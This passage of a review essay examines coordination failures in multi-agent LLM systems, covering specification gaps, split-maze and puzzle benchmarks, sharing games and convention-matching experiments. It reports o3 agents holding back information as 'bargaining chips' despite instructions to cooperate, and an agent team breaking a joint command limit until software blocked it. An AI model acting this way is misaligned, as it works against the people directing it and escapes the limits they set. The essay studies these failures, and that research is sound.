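Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could fix the problem by merging the code of two agents with opposing preferences. On 53 tasks, the two agents again worked from the method signatures alone (L3). When the merging agent also had only the signatures, its version passed 52.7% of the tests. When it had the full specification, its version passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent that had the full specification from the start (88.3%).

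The merging agent sometimes also received a report of where the two pieces of code conflicted. The report made no difference to the average score with the bare specification, and with the full specification the score fell to 82.3%. Knowing that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary doesn't help the merging agent if it can't tell which was right. Similarly, in the retailer's report, an alert that the two agents used different time zones would not show which one the retailer wanted.

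Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is sufficient for recovery. However, a merging agent with the full specification could write the class from scratch, and a single agent doing that passes 88% of the tests. Without the full specification, the merging agent did about as well as a single agent with the same bare signatures (52.7% against 55.8%). When the two separate agents had the full specification, their combined code passed only 58.2% of the tests. The specification therefore led to recovery when one agent used it to settle every choice, which supports Yan's advice to keep decisions in one place at least as much as it supports writing better instructions.

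The baseline code in this experiment, written without a merging agent, passed no tests, although the same arrangement had scored 24.6% in the main experiment. A worked example in the paper may explain why. Both agents named their class `Unknown`, and one wrote a method for adding students whose parameters differed from the specification. Tests written for the original class would probably fail on such code however it stored its data.

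### Two situations that look the same

Heng (2026) gives the theoretical argument for this view in *Global Coherence*. The central theorem concerns situations that look identical to an agent but call for different actions, as the retailer's refund illustrates. The refund agent sees a refund at 04:45 UTC on 4 March and a request for refunds by day. The only correct entry is 3 March if the retailer wants New York dates and 4 March if it wants UTC dates.

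1. The agent receives exactly the same input in both situations.
2. Any fixed method of turning inputs into answers therefore gives the same answer in both.
3. No single date is correct in both.
4. So whatever the method is, it gives a wrong answer in at least one of them.

A better model is a better method at step 2, but it does nothing about step 1. In Heng's notation, Ω(x) is what the agent observes in situation x and C(x) is the set of actions that are correct there. A method that is always correct exists if and only if, for every observation y,

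⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x with Ω(x) = y.

In words, all the situations that could lie behind an observation must have at least one correct action in common.

Guessing at random does not solve this problem. With two situations, an agent that flips a coin is right half the time. With k situations that each need a different action, its chances of being right in each of them add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the chance is no better than 1/k. Discussion does not help either if the agents learn nothing new from outside. If the sales agent also doesn't know which dates the retailer wants, the two agents can't find out by talking to each other.

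But they can agree to use the same dates, which would be enough for an order that should cancel out. The theorem is about finding the intended reading, so it applies equally to a single agent. It does not explain why two agents missing the same information would fill the gap differently.

It also gives a worst-case guarantee rather than a forecast. If 95 retailers in 100 want local dates, a model that has learned this will usually be right, unlike one that hasn't. Ability therefore still matters when some readings are more likely than others. The impossibility disappears if some action is correct in every situation. For example, if the retailer would accept a report that gave both dates for every refund, the agent would never have to guess.

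Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks with GPT-6 Sol. Each task was a log of 60 changes to a shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. When the last change was visible, the model got all 40 right. When Heng hid it, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, depending on how much it reasoned. Adding a second agent to check the answer resulted in 13 correct answers out of 40, and taking a vote over five attempts resulted in 13 out of 39. The model got all 40 right again when it was given a sentence stating the missing fact or a tool to look it up. Heng built these tasks to be impossible without that fact, so the results confirm the theorem but don't show how often real assignments lack necessary information.

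In another of Heng's experiments, which was closer to real work, dividing the context did cause contradictions. The task was to match terms across several vocabularies, such as deciding whether "author" in one means the same as "author of paper" in another. An agent that saw all the proposed matches left no contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents running on the same model each saw only one pair of vocabularies, their merged results contained contradictions in 9 of the 40, none of which was visible within any single pair.

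However, shared information is not always enough. Heng also gave a team a joint limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running total. The violations stopped only when software refused the twenty-first command. The third view cannot explain why agents that could see the total still exceeded the limit.

### The cost of complete instructions

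The usual objection is that nobody can write complete instructions. Every task involves countless details, most of which don't matter, and the person who sets it often learns which ones do only when the work comes back wrong. Sharing all the context instead takes a lot of compute, and long contexts make models worse at using what is in them. Competent colleagues handle incomplete instructions by noticing what is missing and asking. On this argument, when an agent guesses instead of asking, the failure comes from its limited capability, not its instructions.

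Defenders of the view can reply to the first part that instructions need only be sufficient, not complete. Under Heng's theorem, an agent needs only the facts that change which action is correct. Ten sentences are enough to settle ten open choices between two options, even though those choices allow 1,024 readings of the task.

It is hard to know which ten. Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Finding a sufficient set that is slightly too large is much easier. Heng's procedure looks for two situations that need different decisions but look the same, adds a field that tells them apart, and repeats until it finds no more such pairs. In 200 simulated purchasing projects, it found such a set at 28% of the cost of sharing every field.

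This result offers limited reassurance because the procedure began with a list of about twelve possible fields and an exact statement of the rules, and a retailer who asks for a sales report has neither. Heng also introduced a purchasing freeze in 50 of the projects. None of the fields recorded it, so the procedure could only report that the question was unresolved. The objection therefore still holds for most tasks in ordinary language. Whoever writes the brief can remove the ambiguities they foresee, and worked examples may be an easy way to do so, but some ambiguities will remain.

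### Whether a good agent would ask

The remaining option is to ask for clarification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* recommends that an agent do this or put off acting when a request is underspecified, and MAST treats failing to ask as a fault. An answer from the user is new information in Heng's sense, so it can resolve an ambiguity that reasoning cannot.

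If a system's design gives agents no way to ask questions, their failure to ask is a fault of the design. Anthropic's subagents could not consult each other, and Chacón Sartori's agents could not send messages at all.

The agent also has to notice that information is missing. GPT-6 Sol apparently did in Heng's experiment, since its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the last change was hidden. But in a follow-up with two Claude models and 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most six right, far fewer than the 27 or so expected from random guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks it named the version in force before the hidden change, as if that change had made no difference. How an agent responds to missing information therefore depends on the model.

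Some gaps in instructions are harder to notice than a missing line in a log. The phrase "each day" does not look ambiguous to an agent that has always worked with New York dates, or to one that has always worked with UTC, because each has a complete and sensible reading of its own brief. The ambiguity shows only when someone compares the two readings. In a divided system, the orchestrator is the agent best placed to do that, but it wrote both briefs and may not have noticed the ambiguity either.

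## Whether teams fail at tasks that one agent can do alone

One way to test the three views is to take a task that a model can do alone and split the information between two copies of that model, so that together they have everything the single agent had. If the single agent succeeds and the pair fails, the model's inability to solve the task can't be the reason.

The comparisons so far meet this condition only in part, because many of the CooperBench tasks and MuSiQue questions were also too hard for a single agent. A cleaner test uses tasks that one agent nearly always gets right.

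Even then, a pair can fail for several reasons that all produce the same score. Suppose two agents each hold half the map of a maze and agree on a route that runs into a wall. One agent may have written positions as row then column while the other read them as column then row, which is a divergent reading. The agent that could see the wall may never have mentioned it, so its partner didn't know it was there. Or one agent may have proposed a bad route and the other agreed without checking, even though it knew enough to reject it.

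### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, introduced this design with mazes of six by six cells. Each agent saw about half the cells, and the two halves together made up the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but a move counted only when both had agreed to it. Another model then extracted the route from the conversation, and software checked it under many possible coordinate systems, so a pair lost nothing by choosing an unusual notation. The score was

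(a − b) ÷ a

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

The researchers tested 32 models in three conditions, with 100 runs in each. About half of the models were nearly perfect when one agent saw the whole maze. When one agent received two half-maps and had to combine them, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When two copies of a model each held one half-map and had to combine them through conversation, nearly all the models did significantly worse.

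The losses were especially large for distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5 lost almost nothing, even on ten-by-ten mazes, while GPT-5-nano lost a great deal.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 diverged in much the same way as the retailer's agents. One copy gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the other used column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so agreeing on them did not reveal the difference. But the first copy had also described as open a cell that it could not see, so even this example involves an ordinary mistake as well as a difference in interpretation.

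An experiment with opening messages gives better evidence that shared notation matters. OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by defining a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map symbols and little else. Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the first message of a conversation and then replaced it with a weaker model. The weaker pairs did substantially better with this opening, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given them the solution. However, o3's message also started the exchange of facts. Testing a message that contained only the coordinate system would have shown how much of the gain came from aligning the agents' readings.

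Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents split up and explored the maze separately. Davidson and colleagues accept that their instructions did not clearly rule this out, but the grading software could not follow two routes and gave these pairs lower scores. If both agents understood the game this way, they shared an interpretation that differed from the researchers'.

### Thirty-two puzzles

Mazes are only one kind of task, and an unusual one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 puzzles and tested it on 11 models from seven providers. Their "tax" is the coordination loss defined earlier:

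tax = solo score − paired score

The solo score is for one agent that has the whole puzzle and reviews its answer once. The paired score is for two copies of the same model that each have part of the puzzle and can exchange messages up to 50 times. Both scores are averages over 50 runs and range from 0 to 1. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.95 alone and 0.60 in a pair loses 0.35. Dividing that loss by the solo score gives 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or 37%, which allows easy puzzles to be compared with hard ones.

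The puzzles are of three types. Spatial puzzles include mazes and street maps. Relational puzzles concern connections in a network, such as who is whose ancestor in a family tree. Constraint puzzles include seating plans, meeting schedules and logic grids. As in the maze study, another condition gave a single agent both partial views.

| Family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average loss as a share of the solo score |
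|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (11 puzzles) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational (11) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint (10) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The average loss across all the puzzles was 28%. A single agent with both partial views kept between 93% and 97% of its score, so combining the views was not the main difficulty. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine the views by exchanging messages. This is hard to explain if teams fail because their model can't solve the problem.

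Sun and colleagues wanted puzzles that one agent could solve easily, but a single agent lost a quarter of the available points on the spatial ones. The subtraction allows for this on average, but a model that can barely solve a maze alone may fail when it also has to keep track of a conversation.

The weakest models lost about half their solo score when paired. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and apparently 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and apparently 0.869 when paired, a loss of 8%. The paper defines the paired scores in two different ways, but they make sense only as scores for two copies of the same model. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one agent.

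Part of the loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from the review that the single agent carried out. Without it, the solo score falls from 0.945 to 0.899, and the loss shrinks from 0.076 to 0.030. Sun and colleagues write that dropping the review would if anything increase the loss, but a lower solo score reduces it. Including the review is still reasonable, as they argue, because a partner's messages also give an agent chances to reconsider. For GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, the review made almost no difference.

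### Four points at which conversations fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations in its own words. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and assigned each theme to one of four stages. The shares below come from adding up the published counts.

| Stage | What a successful pair does | Share of the 700 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
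| Grounding | Bases every claim on something that one of the agents was given | 40% |
| Querying | Asks the partner for a specific fact | 12% |
| Integration | Writes out the combined facts before making the decisive claim | 33% |
| Re-derivation | Has the receiving agent work through the answer again before the pair finishes | 15% |

"Grounding" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Clark and Brennan. A claim must have a source, but the two agents don't have to understand it in the same way.

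Sun and colleagues' example of a grounding failure looks like a difference in interpretation. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were working on a street map, and one listed eight walls. Six were in the wrong place, with coordinates such as (1,3) instead of (3,1) and (4,2) instead of (2,4). The other two, (1,1) and (3,3), are the same in either order, so the whole list makes sense if read as column then row. Sun and colleagues call the misplaced walls fabricated, but an agent that writes coordinates in a different order has not invented walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates in the next message but did not question the walls, and the pair planned their route around them.

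The querying example is about missing facts. Two copies of GPT-4o mini each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing one clue at a time, never asked each other for anything, and stopped with 1 of 12 entries correct. Nothing suggests that they understood the puzzle or the clues differently.

In the integration example, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed a first move through a maze and asked what its partner could see after moving. The partner replied with the word that ends the game. It may have used the word to confirm a move, in which case the agents interpreted the rules differently, or it may simply have made a mistake.

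The re-derivation example is a clear case of an unchecked answer. An agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), stated in the same message that (3,4) was open, and ended the game before its partner could reply. A single agent could contradict itself in the same way.

So a divergent reading can cause a grounding failure, and possibly an integration failure, but either label can apply without one. Most failures can't be assigned to a single stage. An automated judge labelled 67% of the failed conversations as having faults at two or more stages and 13% as having none. Four human experts relabelled 100 conversations, and the judge agreed moderately well with their majority (kappa between 0.51 and 0.73).

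None of the 16 themes describes two agents using different notations, which is surprising because the researchers chose puzzles that allow several notations. Such differences may have been uncommon, or GPT-4o mini, which described the failures, may have missed a swapped axis just as the agents did.

### Why puzzles with several coordinate systems lose most

An agent can number the cells of a maze from 0 or from 1, start from any of the four corners, and put either the row or the column first. That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 coordinate systems, so the pair (2,3) can refer to many cells. In a seating plan, both agents have the guests' names, so "Maria" refers to the same person for both of them even if they number the seats differently.

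A single mistake also affects more of the score in a maze than in a set of questions about a family tree. A route is scored by how far it stays valid, so correct steps after an early mistake earn no credit. If two agents misunderstand one question about a family tree, they lose only the points for that question. Sun and colleagues offer both explanations for the size of the spatial losses.

Their results don't separate the two. Spatial puzzles were also harder for a single agent. In one set of runs, they took 36 turns on average, compared with about 10 for the other families, and longer conversations give agents more chances to lose track of where they are. A direct test would be to give both agents the same labelled grid and change nothing else. If most of the spatial loss disappeared, differing coordinates would be the likely cause.

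### A prompt that recovers part of the loss

Sun and colleagues changed the agents' instructions, adding one rule for each stage. Agents had to cite a source for every quantity, ask a specific question in their second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Before either agent could finish, the other had to show that it had recalculated the result.

Together, the rules recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The share was 27% for spatial puzzles, 41% for relational ones and 52% for constraint puzzles. But the average score rose by 0.079 in the main results and by only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in a comparison in the appendix. That starting score is well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so the test probably used weaker models.

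The researchers also removed one rule at a time. The other three recovered only 10% of the loss without the rule about recalculating, 18% without the rule about asking questions, and 28% without the rule about sources. Removing the rule about combining facts made almost no difference. The estimates are uncertain, but failing to check answers and ask questions seems to account for much of the loss that instructions can recover.

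None of the rules requires the agents to agree on a notation, so the 38% doesn't measure the effect of aligning their interpretations. Some of the gain may still come from catching differences between these interpretations, because an agent that retraces a route on its own half of the map will notice when the route passes through a wall.

A failure that a prompt can fix may still come from a limit of the model, although Sun and colleagues argue otherwise. Prompts often improve a single agent's work too, as they did for GPT-4o mini on DROP. A model that checks its partner's work only when told to has a weakness that a better model might not have.

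### When helping costs nothing

In these puzzles, both agents get the same score and neither gains by withholding a fact. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that share a goal but also have separate earnings.

Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. Each agent started with some of the 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed which agents had which pieces. Agents could ask for pieces, send them, and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece was free and the sender kept a copy, but only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

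The best strategy is simply for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204. Teams of o3 reached 17% of that figure, while teams of the older and weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

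A low total could mean that agents would not share information or that they did not know how to get and use it. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents only had to decide whether to send what others asked for, so a low score points to a failure to share. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score points to a lack of competence. The table gives the results as a percentage of the best strategy.

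| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When information arrived automatically, o3 did almost everything right, so it was able to play. But it scored only 15% when all it had to do was send information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at getting and using what it needed.

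The agents' private notes support the idea that o3 held information back on purpose. In 39% of them, o3 wrote about withholding pieces or using them as leverage. In one note, it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used no such language in their notes.

Unwillingness to share is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini's results. In the normal game, it sent 95 pieces of truthful information for every 100 requests it received. Its score fell from 50% to 17% only when software began making the requests. An agent that did not want to share would have withheld information in the normal game too. o3-mini may have struggled with a larger number of requests, and Yadav and colleagues allow that some agents may have failed to send information rather than chosen not to.

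The o3 agents treated a cooperative game as a market, which could be called a misreading of the task. It would be a shared misreading rather than a divergent one, since every agent in the team ran on the same model and had the same instructions. The researchers also told the agents the best strategy, including to send information to anyone who requested it. Going by the reported gains, this raised GPT-5 mini from 39% to about 77% of the maximum, but o3 only from 17% to about 31%. Giving the sender a small bonus for each piece of information raised o3 to about 49%. Clarifying the task therefore helped, but misunderstanding was not o3's only problem.

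### Whether better models lose less

The two studies seem to disagree about whether this problem will go away as models improve. Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls with every increase in model capability. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between their teams' results and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

Both findings are weaker than they sound. The chart of losses by model in *The Collaboration Tax* appears to sort the models by average loss rather than by a separate measure of capability, which would guarantee a perfect ordering. The contrast between the extremes is still convincing, because GPT-5 is clearly more capable than GPT-4.1 nano. The correlation of 0.16 comes from only eight models. By the standard approximation, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a strong relation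 in either direction remains possible.

The studies also measure different things. A paired score compares a model's performance in a pair with its performance alone. The information game has no solo baseline, so its totals don't separate how well a model can play from how readily it shares information. GPT-4.1 mini is the only model in both studies.

The maze study also included o3, the model that withheld information in the information game. In the maze, o3 began conversations by explaining its notation and requesting the information it needed, and it performed well enough that Davidson and colleagues used it to improve weaker pairs. The difference in its behavior therefore seems to come mostly from the task. An agent in the maze can't reach the goal unless its partner does, whereas agents in the information game had separate earnings, could see everyone else's, and gained nothing by helping.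 Greater capability may reduce the errors agents make when they are trying to cooperate without making them more likely to cooperate.

Pairing a weak model with a strong one also reduces the loss. On the puzzles in Sun and colleagues' study, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, while GPT-4.1 nano paired with GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76. The mixed pair did slightly better when GPT-4.1 nano went first. In the mazes, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 did better when o3, the stronger model, went first (0.77 against 0.62), so the better order may depend on the task.

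Most of these models date from 2025, and the few results on newer ones are mixed. On CooperBench, the loss was still large for Claude Opus 4.6. It was much smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5, although the set-up had also changed. In *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents acting in simulated physical environments, models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini did best overall. InternVL3.5, however, worked well alone but cooperated badly. The solo and paired tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much each model loses by working in a pair.

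Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested newer small models on split mazes in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. When two copies each saw half the map and sent each other their full responses, they solved almost none. This drop is larger than in most of the earlier results, but the test was also stricter because the agents had a fixed number of messages to choose each move and a maze counted only if they solved it completely.

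The agents did better when they sent each other only probabilities for the four possible moves and a separate program corrected these for bias. After four rounds of messages, the success rates of all four models tested were at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities. For GPT-5.4 nano, however, a crude rule worked about as well. Whenever the model favoured going up or left, the rule replaced its answer with equal probabilities for down and right, which were the correct moves 97% of the time. Much of the improvement for this model therefore came from correcting poor guesses about mazes rather than from helping the agents understand each other.

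Training can also improve teamwork without a more capable model. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the best option. The reward for sharing a rating depends on how much it helps the other agents. If a message raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each gains one bit of information, so the reward is two bits minus a small penalty for the message's length. Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using what they hear.

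The trained models improved on all seven collaboration tests they had not seen before, including the puzzles from *The Collaboration Tax*, while their general abilities changed little. Some of the coordination loss in these small models could therefore be removed without much change in their general abilities. The rating game leaves little room for agents to interpret the task differently, since every rating belongs to a named option and a named attribute. Most of the improvement probably came from agents getting better at sharing, requesting and using facts, which suggests that much of the original loss had little to do with how they interpreted the task.

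## How far agents' readings of the same task diverge

Paired agents' scores show how much performance a team loses, but not whether its members understood the task differently. Researchers can study these differences more directly by questioning agents while they work, or by giving several agents the same task separately and comparing what they do. If competent agents nearly always interpret the same instructions the same way, differences in interpretation can't explain many failures.

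### Questioning agents while they work

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, took the first approach. They adapted four experiments from research on human teams:

- In Shape Factory, each agent can make one shape cheaply but needs others, so the agents have to trade.
- In DayTrader, agents repeatedly choose between a private investment and a group fund that earns more overall but divides the returns equally.
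- In Hidden Profile, three agents choose a candidate. The facts they all know favour the wrong one, so they have to pool the facts that only one of them knows.
- In the Map Task, a guide describes a route to a follower whose map shows landmarks but no route.

After every action, the software asked each agent about the situation, what its partners were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself. A language model called SBERT then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The alignment between two answers, with lists u and v, is their cosine similarity:

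alignment = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages over teams running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and Llama 4.

| Question about | Shape Factory | DayTrader | Hidden Profile | Map Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| Partners' intent | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
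| The agent's own plan | 0.868 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.764 |

In three of the four tasks, the agents' answers differed most on their partners' intent. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents may describe a situation similarly but disagree about what their partners are trying to do.

The questions may explain some of this divergence. In the Map Task, a guide should answer that its partner is trying to draw a route, and a follower should answer that its partner is trying to describe one, so their answers differ even when both are right. The agents' own plans should also differ because their roles do, and these had the lowest alignment of all in that task. A better test would compare what the guide thinks the follower plans to do with what the follower says it plans to do.

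The score could also miss important differences. "I am grouping refunds by New York date" and "I am grouping refunds by UTC date" would probably be scored as very similar, though that difference was enough to spoil the retailer's report. An alignment of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that two agents interpret the task the same way.

### Alignment and success

Chen and colleagues compared average alignment across tasks and group sizes, not between successful and failed runs, so their results don't show whether alignment predicts success. They do show that alignment can accompany failure. DayTrader had the highest alignment overall, and its alignment rose further as groups grew from three agents to nine. Judging from the logs, this happened because the agents converged on private investment to avoid being exploited, which reduced the group's earnings. One agent reported that the others considered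 the private return "too reliable to risk on the group pot".

In Shape Factory, alignment fell as groups grew. Agents with ordinary instructions became richer in larger groups, perhaps because they had more trading partners, but a smaller share of them completed their orders. Lower alignment therefore went with worse results on order completion but not on wealth.

The Map Task gives better evidence that comparing readings can help. The guide normally could not see what the follower was drawing. When it could, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98, and corrections rose from none to 36% of the follower's drawing actions. A misplaced line shows the guide that the follower interpreted an instruction differently, but the drawing also shows where the follower is, so either could explain the gain. Accuracy rose for three of the four models but fell for Qwen3.6, from 0.52 to 0.23.

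The agents' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In the ordinary Map Task, Llama 4 agents reported an average confidence of 0.95 but drew the route with an accuracy of 0.05.

### Two equally good conventions

Two agents can diverge because of random sampling, different context or different underlying models. The agents in each of these teams shared a model but had different roles, personas or private facts, so the alignment scores mix the effects of sampling and context.

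*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses small games to separate the effects of sampling from those of differences between models. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which it is. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, which doesn't affect the score. She can also remove the wall, which takes 5 points off their score but lets Bob see the animal, so they finish with 5. Either player can instead end the game, in which case they score a point or less.

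The light could mean "cat" or "dog". Both conventions work perfectly if the players share one, but they have no chance to agree on it beforehand. If p is the probability that they use the same convention, signalling with the light earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than the safe 5 points only if p is above 3/4. If each player picks a convention at random, p is 1/2 and the average is zero.

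Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs that could play both Alice and Bob. In self-play, one program plays both parts, so the two always share a convention. In cross-play, one program plays Alice and another plays Bob. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their programs would play with independently written partners.

| Model that wrote the program | Self-play | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
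|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Coordination failed in none of the self-play games, 37% of the games between programs written by the same model, and 51% of those between programs written by different models. The programs written by the same model also shared a prompt, so only variation between runs of the model can explain their failures. On average, separate runs of one model diverged nearly three-quarters as often as different models did.

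Results varied widely around the average. Gemini's programs always matched each other, and GPT-5.2's nearly always did, but these two models' programs matched other models' programs least often. Claude's programs usually clashed with each other. The scores for individual models are rough because each model wrote only six programs, which gave three same-model pairs.

Programs can also assign roles differently. In another game, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a narrow stretch that fits only one of them, and they lose a point for every turn until they have swapped places. Claude's programs lost 5 points when paired with themselves and an average of 68 when paired with a different program written by Claude. That average is consistent with two of the three pairs blocking each other for 100 turns. Every program could get through the tunnel, but only with a partner that used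 the same rule for who goes first.

### What agents assume about their partners

Hayler and colleagues also had models play the cat and dog game move by move, giving their reasons. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose the convention that the light meant a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Both had the rules right, but each relied on its partner to make the same arbitrary choice. The retailer's two agents made a similar mistake when each used a sensible rule for dates without considering that the other might use a different one.

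This can also count as a capability limit, because a more careful player would have noticed that no convention existed and removed the wall. Hayler and colleagues point to a poor grasp of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs, but say their experiments can't separate the two.

Newer models do not reliably avoid the mistake. As Alice, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of trials, while the older GPT-5.2 removed it in about 75%. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but removed it in 74% of trials at high effort. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed it.

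Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to tell which animal it was. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on sharing a habit with its copy, but it had no such habit.

Mismatched conventions also caused most failures in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In a common failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that all the hinted cards were safe to play, but the player giving it had not followed that convention.

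Agents agree much more often when one option stands out. In a game with nearly the same structure as the cat and dog game, the signals were A and C and the cards were 1 and 2. Programs written by different models scored 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. "Cat" and "dog" don't match "on" and "off" as obviously. Some programs used alphabetical order, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which led to the opposite convention.

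We should therefore expect agents to agree on many ambiguous requests, but not on those with several natural answers. These games also allowed no discussion. One message could have clarified what the light meant, but agents that work in parallel, like the subagents in Anthropic's research system, may have no chance to send one.

Hayler and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led every pair of models they tested to remove the wall and earn the safe 5 points. The instruction did this by stopping the agents from signalling rather than by helping them agree. In a ten-round version, where players had time to establish a convention, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.2's average score from 83 to 50.

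### The same agent on another run

Sampling matters in longer tasks too. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, ran agents eight times from the same starting point on tasks that involved users and tools. At each turn, a language model compared what the agent did in two runs, giving 0 if the actions were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 if neither was clear. If d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the scores for successive turns, the divergence is the average over pairs of runs of

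d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later turns less weight. With γ at 0.5, two runs that match on the first turn, are unclear on the second and contradict each other on the third have a divergence of 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A perfectly consistent agent would score 0.

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.672 on the ToolSandbox benchmark and 0.873 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Both scores were measured at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next token. Runs can still differ because computers may round numbers slightly differently, and because tools and users do not always reply the same way. A small, random difference early on then leaves each run with a different history in its context.

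Two copies of a model in a team vary at least as much as two runs of one agent, so any estimate of how often teamwork leads agents to diverge should subtract this variation. Similarly, a test of aligned readings has to compare reruns with aligned readings to reruns without them. The score also measures actions rather than readings, and two runs can understand a request identically but look up the customer and the flight in a different order.

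### Different models choosing tools

Agents running on different models may pick different tools for the same task. In *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, Al-Masri (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Mistral Large 2 to rank ten web services for each of 15 tasks, such as finding events or forecasting the weather.

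On average, two models had in common 36% of the services that either one listed. For two lists of ten, that means about five shared services. The average correlation between the models' orderings of the services was 0.45 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation), ranging from 0.15 for ChatGPT and Mistral to 0.65 for Claude and DeepSeek. The models agreed more about well-defined jobs, such as converting speech to text, than about open-ended ones, such as judging the sentiment of a text.

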